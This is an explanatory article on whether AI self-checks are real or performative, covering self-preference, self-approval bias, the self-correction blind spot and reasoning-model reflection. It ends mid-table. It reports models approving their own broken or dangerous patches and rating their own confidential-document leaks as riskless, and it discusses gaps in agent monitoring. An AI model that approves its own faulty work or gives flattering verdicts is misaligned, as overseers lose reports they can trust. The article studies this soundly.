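# Genuine disagreement and adversarial opposition in AI self-evaluation

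## What makes an AI system's check on itself real or merely performative?

Self-evaluation in artificial intelligence is the practice of having a model judge work that it, or a copy of it, produced. The model is nearly always a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. A language model can write a piece of software, then read it back and declare it correct. Developers increasingly rely on these checks, mostly because human reviewers are slower and more expensive than another pass by the model.

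An AI system's check on itself is useful only if its verdict depends on whether the work is sound. A check is performative if it looks like scrutiny, with criteria, a paragraph of reasons, or a score out of ten, but returns much the same verdict whatever it receives. The familiar case is rubber-stamping, where the checker approves faulty work about as often as sound work, but a checker that objects to everything is just as uninformative.

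In discussions of self-evaluation, the author produces the work, the critic looks for faults in it, and the judge (a person or a model) decides whether it passes. One model often fills all three roles.

### Where models check their own work

The simplest way for a model to check its own work is the critique-and-revise loop. The model drafts an answer, is told to list what is wrong with it, and then uses the list to revise the draft. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the listed faults are real. A model told to find problems can always write something that sounds like one, and when the draft was already fine, the result is an invented objection.

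A smaller version of the loop happens within single answers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. In it, the model often appears to double-check earlier steps.

The stakes are higher when a model approves actions. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a mail account, to take a series of actions with little human involvement. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes how common self-approval has become: coding agents review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base), tool-using assistants decide whether an action they have proposed is safe to execute, and safety pipelines ask a model to approve its own output before a user sees it. In each case the verdict determines whether the action or output goes ahead, so a wrong approval lets bad code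 into the code base or sends out a confidential email. The paper also finds that models rate an identical action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

Models also grade training data, which is less visible and probably matters more. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can score attempts with a test when one exists, such as checking whether a program ran or a sum is correct. When no test exists, they often use a language model as the grader, sometimes a version of the model being trained. The grader's mistaken approvals can do more damage than mistakenly approving one code change because they train the model to repeat the errors the grader missed.

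AI laboratories also rate their own progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, presents the index as one of three measurements meant to give the public a view into a frontier laboratory. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 no human is in the loop. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

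The evidence behind these figures is internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate these records, so its models rated how much of the work its models had led. This is still a form of self-evaluation, although the ratings concern who did the work rather than whether it was good. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself names the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk.

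### Two rates

You can tell whether an AI system's check on itself is real mostly by comparing how often it approves sound work with how often it approves faulty work. The more these rates differ, the more information the check provides. If they are equal, an approval should not change your confidence in the work.

In a hypothetical example, three checkers review the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The lenient checker approves 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. The selective checker approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The indiscriminate objector rejects 40% of both, so it approves 60% of each.

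| Checker | Sound answers approved (of 80) | Faulty answers approved (of 20) | Share of approved answers that are sound | Share of rejected answers that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 78.4 | 19 | 80.5% | 38.5% |
| Selective | 72 | 6 | 92.3% | 63.6% |
| Indiscriminate objector | 48 | 12 | 80% | 20% |

Before any check, a randomly chosen answer had an 80% chance of being right. Approval from the lenient checker raises that to only 80.5%, a tiny gain for reading 100 answers, while approval from the selective checker raises it to 92.3%. Approval from the indiscriminate objector leaves it at 80%. People tend to miss this last case because the objector looks tough: it rejected 40 of the 100 answers and no doubt gave reasons each time. But its verdicts had no connection with which answers were wrong, so the judge learned no more from them than from a checker that approved everything.

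Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an approved piece of work is sound as sa / (sa + (1 − s)b), where s is the share of work that is sound before checking. In terms of odds, approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by a/b. The odds here start at 4 to 1. The selective checker has an a/b of 3, so its approval raises the odds to 12 to 1. The lenient checker has an a/b of about 1.03, and the indiscriminate objector has an a/b of exactly 1.

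The lenient checker's rejections are more informative than its approvals, since the answers it rejects are wrong 38.5% of the time, compared with 20% of all answers. But it rarely rejects anything, and it catches only one in twenty of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to a checker's quality. The lenient checker gives the right verdict on 79.4 answers out of 100, while approving everything unread would score 80. The confidence an approval deserves also depends on how often the author is wrong. If half the answers were wrong, an answer approved by the same selective checker would have only a 75% chance of being right.

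Many checkers return a score and let someone else choose the pass mark. Each pass mark gives a different pair of rates, one for how often sound work passes and one for how often faulty work does. A common summary of all the pairs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn sound piece of work scores higher than a randomly drawn faulty one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Khullar and colleagues use it to compare how well models tell working code patches from broken ones, as determined by a test suite. Adding two points to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, and anyone who knows about the bias can correct for it by raising the pass mark by two. But if a checker adds two points only to faulty work, it loses some of its ability to tell faulty work from sound work, and changing the pass mark can't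 restore it.

### What published figures leave out

Calculating either rate requires knowing, for at least a sample, which work was faulty. Without that, even very large counts are little evidence of how well a check works. Anthropic's post also covers the monitoring of its internal agents, about 30,000 of which were running at any one time in August. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a screening system looked at every action before the agents carried it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. The monitor would have had the same block rate if the agents had attempted 21,000 harmful actions and it had stopped them all, or if they had attempted a million and it had let about 98% through, even with every block correct. A separate system reviews transcripts afterward. Mint reports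 that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and that about 50 go to humans. Reading those 50 might show a person what the automated stages got right, at least for transcripts that get that far, but it can't reveal much about what the first filter never flagged.

The same reasoning applies to the 26%. Here the two rates are how often the rating model credits Claude with leading a task when Claude did lead it, and how often it does so when a human led. If those rates stayed fixed, over-crediting alone can't explain the figure. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with one in five human-led tasks would have reported about 20% in February, and the February figure was under 1%. So either most of the rise is real or the rater's errors increased too. The second is plausible because the line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a human directed the work, which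 is hard to tell from a Slack thread, and presumably more of the work was near that line in August than in February. Finding out would require rating a sample by other means.

Anthropic did something similar in a different study, which looked at what people use its coding tool Claude Code for. A model read each session's transcript and labelled it, and Anthropic compared the labels with telemetry, the automatic record of whether the session added or deleted any lines of code. The telemetry is an outside check, meaning evidence of correctness that does not come from a model's opinion. More than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. But this figure corresponds to the 92.3% in the table above, not to either of the two rates, and it does not measure how many code-changing sessions the model labelled as something else.

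METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, has since studied a question related to the index. Anthropic gave it internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speed-up coming from AI itself. The estimate is consistent with a rising index but does not confirm the 26%.

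METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but disagrees with the company in considering it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer that can reach unwelcome conclusions, and sometimes does, could be a real check. But readers have to take part of that check on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

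### What "genuine disagreement" can mean

A system may be able to check itself only if it can disagree with itself. But "disagree with itself" can mean three different things, and people who argue about the claim often mean different ones.

Disagreement is sincere when the critic's own verdict, reached without being told which side to take, differs from the author's. For a language model, that verdict need be no more than the answer it gives to a neutral question. A model can disagree with itself in this sense because it generates text with an element of chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Spotting an error is also sometimes much easier than avoiding it. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is quick, while finding the factors may not be. But a sincere critic can still be wrong, so sincerity makes the check more valid only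 if the critic's verdict reliably reflects whether the work is correct.

Another kind of check is assigned opposition, in which the critic argues against the work because it is assigned or rewarded to do so, as a defence lawyer argues for a client. This provides opposition even when the critic doesn't hold a contrary view. The risk is that a reward for finding faults is in practice a reward for reporting them, and on sound work the critic can only report invented ones. Comparing how often the critic rejects sound work and faulty work can reveal this problem. If the two rates are the same, training has produced a critic that objects indiscriminately.

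The remaining sense requires only that the models make different mistakes, whatever their attitude. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 20 wrong, and one serves as critic by approving whatever matches its own answer. If they fail on the same 20 questions, the critic approves everything, and confidence in an approved answer stays at 80%. If their errors are independent, the critic approves 64 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones, and that confidence rises to 94%. The critic is equally capable in both cases, but the errors are less correlated in the second, where the two models fail on the same questions no more often than chance would produce. Real models' errors may be more correlated than one would like. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes an analysis by Goel and colleagues of more than 130 models, in which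 errors grew more alike as the models became more capable.

Each of the three can occur without the others. A critic with an assigned role may raise a correct objection to an answer that it would have endorsed if asked neutrally, and two models with different blind spots may never argue with each other. Experiments can therefore vary the three separately. The question for everything that follows is which of them a valid check needs.

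Writers often use "debate" for two common set-ups that use disagreement between models. In debate proper, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that the exchange will expose the weaker case. The rules maintain the disagreement by requiring each debater to defend its side to the end, whether or not it would have chosen that side.

In multi-agent discussion, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, revise, and settle on a joint answer, usually with no judge. The initial disagreement is sincere, and the procedure is meant to end it. This works when the better argument wins, but not when a model gives way out of sycophancy, agreeing for the sake of agreement rather than because of evidence. The result is disagreement collapse, in which models that began with different answers converge without good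 reason, often on a wrong answer. Anyone who sees only the joint answer will mistake it for a consensus.

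## How leniently do models judge their own work?

In the simplest form of self-evaluation, a model judges its own output. Researchers have studied this since at least 2023 and have repeatedly found models approving their own mistakes. There are at least three possible causes. A model may prefer text in its own style, whatever its quality. It may judge an action leniently because it has already committed to it. Or it may be unable to recognize the error, in which case it would miss the same error in anyone's work.

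The causes of leniency need different remedies. A model that prefers its own style will still favor its writing in a new conversation. Leniency from commitment depends on where the work appears, so a new conversation should remove most of it. If the model can't recognize the error, a new conversation won't help, and the check needs outside evidence or a different critic.

### Early failures

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model tries to fix its first answer without outside feedback. The models struggled to do this on reasoning problems, and sometimes scored worse after the correction than before it. When scores fell, the models had changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

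*LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) attributes poor self-correction to models' inability to locate logical errors, since the models could correct an error once told where it was.

Later experiments measured how much a model's judgement of its own answers improves accuracy. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each model answer a question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. They scored one answer drawn at random, which gives the accuracy of asking once. Then they showed the model all of its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored the choice. The second score minus the first is the model's improvement over a random draw.

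Models gained very little from choosing among their own answers instead of drawing one at random. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models on maths word problems, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. By their count, 54 of the 56 tests gave no reliable evidence that choosing beat a random draw. Some models did worse when they chose. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 got 42.5% of the maths problems right with a random draw and 36.6% with its own pick. GPT-4 Turbo improved slightly, from 93.6% to 94.3%.

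This is weaker evidence about the strongest models than it looks. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, choosing among them can't change the score, so a model that gets 94% of problems right has few chances to improve its score by choosing well. Most of the strongest models did show small gains on nearly every task. For the weaker models, though, choosing among their own answers is close to a performative check.

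The models understood the task. When the researchers replaced the wrong candidates for general-knowledge questions with answers to unrelated questions, the models chose far better than chance. But they couldn't tell their own plausible wrong answers from their right ones, which suggests they couldn't see the errors. Training on next-word prediction may contribute to this. Two older models that had learned partly by filling gaps in text gained more from choosing, by as much as six percentage points on truthfulness, but their training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

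Jiang and colleagues also repeated some earlier experiments in which models had apparently improved their own drafts. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing certain keywords. It mostly just made the sentence longer with each revision, and often ignored its own feedback. Across five such tasks, the models preferred the revised version to the previous one only a little more than half the time.

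### A preference for their own style

A model can favour its own writing without missing any particular error. This self-preference occurs when a model scores its own text above text by people or other models that human annotators consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether a model favours the text *because* it wrote it. All three models tested could pick out their own text more than half the time without special training. Further training made this self-recognition nearly perfect, and across the differently trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

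A correlation like this could have other explanations, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated properties and confirmed that the training had not simply made the models write better. In another experiment, reported in the Alignment Forum post of the same title, they labelled each of two summaries with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference on one dataset, so in that case they seem to have favoured whichever summary carried their own name.

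Models may favour their own work without recognising it as theirs. According to Khullar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues traced self-preference to familiarity: models score text higher when it is predictable to them, and a model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition. If that is right, models should also favour text from closely related models, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found models favouring the output of similar systems.

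A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this kind of preference is not always a bias. Even a bias toward its own style may do little harm when a model judges only its own work. All the answers share that style, so if the bias raises every score equally, a higher pass mark corrects for it. The bias does more harm when the model compares its answers with a rival's, or when it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. There is some evidence that wrong answers benefit more. According to the same review, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that self-preference causes evaluation failures disproportionately when the model itself is wrong.

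### Errors a model can fix but leaves alone

A model may leave an error in its own output because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing an identical error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then letting the model continue. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't be the reason it leaves the error in its own reply. In the simplest example, the error is that 1 + 1 is 3. The model objected and explained addition at some length when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was its own.

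Tsui turned the difference into a single number, the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own output) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own output, although it can fix them in a user's message. If it can't fix any in a user's message either, Tsui sets the value to 0. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recovered from 99.7% of errors on trivial questions when they were in the user's message and 42.7% when they were in its own reply, a blind spot of about 57%.

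Across 14 open models that don't produce extended reasoning before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracies behind that figure and the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own output.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own output | Error in own output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial one-step questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
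| School maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, one version of Llama 4 recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own output, while one version of Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Tsui also found the blind spot in closed models, measuring an average of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, but he couldn't test most other closed models because their developers don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply.

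The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It contains no arithmetic and doesn't show where the error is, so the model must already have had what it needed to fix it. Together with the results for users' messages, this is good evidence that the model has the ability to correct its errors but that the ability isn't triggered.

This result is not yet evidence of a good check, because every problem in the test contains an error. Tsui's test therefore covers only one of the two approval rates, the one for faulty work. "Wait" might also lead a model to abandon right answers, as happened in the earlier self-correction experiments. The scoring partly guards against this, since on most problems the model has to find the right answer, not just object to the given one. But half of the trivial questions ask which of two things is larger or smaller, so rejecting the given answer is enough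 to score.

The headline figure also doesn't measure how often models overlook their own errors in practice, as Tsui says explicitly. He separately tested three small models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected. When he presented these mistakes as coming from a user, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. It's unclear whether they could have caught the rest, but most may well have been beyond them, since models tend to make mistakes on problems they find hard.

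### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui's explanation is that models rarely see anyone correct themselves. People who write example answers for training usually submit polished ones. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several widely used training sets, and the typical example had none. In two sets that reasoning models had generated, the typical example had 30 and 170. (Reasoning models, trained on text of this kind, showed little or no blind spot. Whether their apparent second thoughts are real is a separate matter.)

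Tsui found support for this explanation by training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples containing self-correction, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved at mathematics even though more than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with it, so it presumably picked up a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge.

He also compared two small models' internal activity when the error was the user's with their activity when it was their own, and extracted a pattern that encodes whose turn it is. Subtracting this pattern while the Llama model processed an error in its own output raised its accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size did nothing. "Wait" barely shifted the models' activity along this pattern, so it must work in some other way. The design can't separate who made the error from where it sits in the conversation.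 A user's message also invites a response, whereas a model in the middle of its own answer hasn't been asked to check anything.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account of the cause. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, updating an internal state (a long list of numbers) at each step. If an error slightly disturbs this state, a matrix Jₜ describes how step t changes the disturbance, and the product of these matrices, F, describes how all T steps together change it. The account depends on the spectral radius of F, written ρ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This value determines whether a disturbance would eventually grow or fade if F were applied repeatedly, and it fades if ρ is below 1.

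Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The error then persists in the state and shifts the model's later predictions to agree with it, so the model doesn't detect the error. They also claim that a word like "Wait" triggers a correction when κ, a measure between 0 and 1 of how strongly the word disturbs the state, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60% for two conventionally trained text models, and ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10% for two models trained by reinforcement learning.

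The numbers fit the claim, but the argument has serious problems. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold for "Wait" is zero or negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu place the blind spot in this range, even though they call the threshold vacuous there. To reproduce Tsui's 89.3%, they set ρ to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot to reduce. Their derivation first gives the opposite inequality, that κ must be *below* the threshold, and they then reverse it with a verbal argument.

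The proof of the main claim also depends on treating a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance to its state. But in Tsui's experiment, both errors were fixed text, and only the label showing who was speaking differed. The results table gives a starting blind spot of 64.5%, supposedly an average over four models, but the four figures given elsewhere average about 36%. For now, the training-data explanation has much better support, mainly because changing the data changed the behaviour.

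### Leniency toward a finished action

Tsui didn't ask the model to check its reply in the main experiment. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate their own work, and found that the ratings depended on where the work appeared. They tested ten models, mostly from 2025, on code and on the use of tools such as email. The model rated the same work in one of three settings: in a fresh conversation, where the user presented it; in answer to a follow-up question, after the work had appeared as the model's own earlier turn; or in the same reply that produced it.

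The researchers compared GPT-5's ratings of its own code patches with test results. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, so a broken patch would outrank a working one about 1 time in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 times in 100) when the patches appeared as GPT-5's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when GPT-5 rated them in the same reply in which it wrote them.

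The model's scores rose much more for the broken patches than for the working ones, so raising the pass mark can't fully correct the bias. In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve a dangerous patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher rating given to its own action, were five to ten times rarer.

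Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. In fresh conversations, the average rating of a given patch typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference. The tasks may explain the difference, since a label can more easily change a choice between two similar summaries than the score of one patch judged against a rubric, but the experiments also used different models.

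The researchers also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. Testing a checker on a stored collection of other models' mistakes is convenient but can mislead developers, because the checker could score 0.99 there and do considerably worse on code it wrote itself.

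A model can even be too harsh on others' work when it is presented as the model's own. In one comparison, ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written. When the format presented the essays as the models' own, seven models rated them as more harmful on average and three as less. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless describe shifts in the model's own favour as more common for these essays. Both could be true if the unfavourable shifts were fewer but larger, but the result is at best mixed.

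The cause of the leniency is still unclear. Khullar and colleagues liken it to the way people escalate their commitment to a decision they have already made, and suggest that training a model to behave like a consistent agent may distort its judgement of itself. In the code tests, the leniency mostly disappeared when someone else had written the patch, whereas Tsui found a large blind spot even when the error placed in the model's reply was someone else's. It seems that a model continuing its own reply often doesn't start checking it, whoever made the error, while a model asked for a verdict does check but goes easier on work it actually produced. "Wait" might fix the first problem but not the second, though neither study tested that.

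Copying the work into a fresh conversation before asking for a rating avoids most of the leniency. Developers may prefer to ask for the rating in the existing conversation because that is easier to build and cheaper to run. The experiments were short and fairly simple, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is after hours of work on a real project.

### Accepting a correction

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (June 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own work, as people sometimes do, and found no sign of it. They used writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or including a particular word. The program confirmed that a draft broke a rule and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking another. Then either the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation,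 or a different model, in a new conversation, decided whether to accept the edit.

Four mid-tier models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to 85 drafts they had written, while fresh models rejected 20.4%. The rejection rate was 5.1 percentage points lower for the models that wrote the drafts, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher, so the data are compatible with no difference. In an earlier round with 27 drafts, both groups accepted 84% of the edits. When models rejected edits to their own drafts, they almost always gave a specific fault. In one case, the edit included the required name but ruined a limerick's rhyme scheme. Only one of the 39 rejections came down to liking the original better, according to the model that classified the reasons.

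The interval suggests that authors have little bias against edits to their own work, but it depends on the fresh judges, which came from other model families and varied widely in strictness. Authors rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of edits in all four families, while fresh judges rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Comparing an author with a strict judge can hide the author's bias. Guey and Bougault accordingly claim only that the bias is "weak or absent" in this setting, and they did not test frontier models or looser tasks such as improving an argument. They also offered the models only good edits, so a model that accepted every edit, possibly out of sycophancy, would have looked receptive.

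Still, the result fits with the others better than it first appears to. Someone who gives a model a specific fix has already located the error, the step that Tyen and colleagues found hardest for models. The model only has to recognise that the fix is an improvement. A model can therefore rate its own work leniently and still be open to correction, so a developer shouldn't take that openness as evidence against leniency.

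How much a fresh conversation helps depends on why the model misses its mistakes. It solved nearly all of the problem for GPT-5, whose ratings of its own patches were almost perfect once the patches no longer appeared as its own. It would have helped very little with the natural mistakes of the small models in Tsui's test, because the models left about nine in ten of them uncorrected even when a user seemed to have made them. Developers can tell which case applies by giving the model the same known mistakes in the original conversation and in a fresh one. If the model catches a mistake only in the fresh conversation, it missed it in the original because it was lenient or never started checking. Mistakes it misses in both are probably beyond its ability to catch, and another copy of the same model is likely to miss them too.

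## Do reasoning models disagree with themselves when they reflect?

Reasoning models write things like "Wait" and "that can't be right" in their long chains of thought. They also had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests with planted errors, so they already seem to do the checking that other models skip. Two studies of these chains of thought seem to conflict. One found that models rarely change an answer once they have reached one. The other found that the text often reads like an argument between different points of view, and that answers tended to be better when there was more argument.

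### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model made 3,427 attempts at problems from five mathematics benchmarks, ranging from fairly easy sets to the AIME, a hard American competition.

To find the answers inside each chain of thought, the researchers gave another language model the problem and the numbered lines of reasoning. It listed every line that offered a candidate answer, which requires identifying the quantity to be found but not solving the problem. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 candidate answers. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

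A program then marked each candidate right or wrong, which gives five possible transitions from one candidate to the next. The model can repeat a right answer or repeat a wrong one, both of which Kang and colleagues call confirmatory. It can replace a wrong answer with a right one, which is corrective. It can also replace a wrong answer with a different wrong one, or a right answer with a wrong one.

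Over 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (words or word fragments) that the models wrote, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures make reflection look less critical than it is. A good check should confirm a right answer, and strong models often get the answer right the first time. The 2% is a share of all transitions, including those that started from a right answer, so it isn't the rate at which models catch their mistakes.

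Another of the group's experiments gives a rough idea of that rate. When the researchers stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of its answers were then wrong, and full reflection would have corrected about a fifth of those, net of any right answers it spoiled. The real share may be lower, because the detector that stopped the model could sometimes have cut it off too early. Reflection therefore corrected some of Qwen3-8B's errors, but it was a weak check.

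### What reflective training data teaches

Models trained on long, reflective chains of thought score better, so the reflection must help somehow. To find out how, Kang and colleagues collected chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had solved a problem and stated the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each chain off at its first through sixth candidate answers and having the model that wrote it finish from there. Each set contained 28 million tokens. Since more reflective chains are longer, the most reflective set covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 in the least reflective.

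The researchers trained two small instruction-following models on each set. On average, the models were 4.05 points more accurate after training on the most reflective set than on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per attempt. The researchers suggest this may be because a long chain of thought shows several ways of solving the same problem.

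Chains of thought that mostly repeat a right answer could hardly have taught models to correct wrong ones. So the researchers also took 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one chain of thought that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. Varying the share of corrective examples in the training data from none to all made no real difference. The trained models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

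Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. In the two models that the group compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Tsui, by contrast, greatly reduced a model's blind spot with a few thousand examples of self-correction. The two results are probably compatible. All of Kang's training sets contained reflection, so every model could have learned to reflect. The remaining mistakes were the models' own, which are often harder for them to fix than planted ones.

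### Asking for a better second look

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 277,000 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, such as making a deduction or looking for errors. They also examined how two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, checked their work after giving an answer. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's checks turned only five wrong answers into right ones, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

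The models rarely worked out why an attempt had failed. In one exception, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a quadrilateral was supposed to have an area of 288, but the triangle containing it had an area of only 81 according to the problem's coordinates. It concluded that the coordinates came from code for drawing the figure and weren't to scale, and started over.

The researchers then tried to produce more reflection of this kind. They took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut off the chain of thought after that answer. They used instructions and examples to have the model look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its approach. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases.

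The models could therefore correct many of the errors. But as in Tsui's tests, every initial answer was wrong, so nobody knows how many right answers the same instructions would have led the models to abandon. Some of the 43 might also have been corrected on a second attempt without those instructions. The two models date from early 2025, and Chen and colleagues report that the newer MiniMax-M2 monitors itself more effectively.

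Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, show how much a second attempt can achieve by itself. They had eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write new trick questions for a psychological test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing item. Three language models graded the questions. Each author model then had to explain what was wrong with its failed questions, write itself advice and try again.

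The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but simply asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. When a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first 85.4% of the time, compared with 74.7% expected by chance from the general mix of faults. For example, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly claimed that it wasn't part of the test. On its second attempt, it defended the riddle and proposed it again.

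The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent criticism of its work and then repeat the fault. Because the graders picked out the failed questions, it can't show whether a model would have doubted its answers unprompted.

Weatherhead and colleagues also report that reasoning models improved less than the others, but the gains they give for the two groups, 3.6 and 11.1 points, don't fit the overall gain of 21.1. Averaging their figures for the individual models gives about 21.6 points for each group. If those figures are right, the reasoning models improved about as much as the others.

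### Arguments within a chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, take a much more favourable view of what reasoning models do. They propose that these models are more accurate partly because their chains of thought simulate a discussion among different points of view. (Discussion among separate models is a different set-up, with its own problems.)

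They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and QwQ-32B, and to four instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four "conversational behaviours" in each chain of thought:

- question and answer, where the text poses a question and then answers it
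- perspective shift, where it moves to a different idea or approach
- conflict of perspectives, where it disagrees with something or corrects it
- reconciliation, where it combines conflicting views.

The table compares each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model from the same family on the same problems. It shows the percentage-point difference in the share of chains of thought that showed the behaviour more than once, after adjusting for length.

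| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
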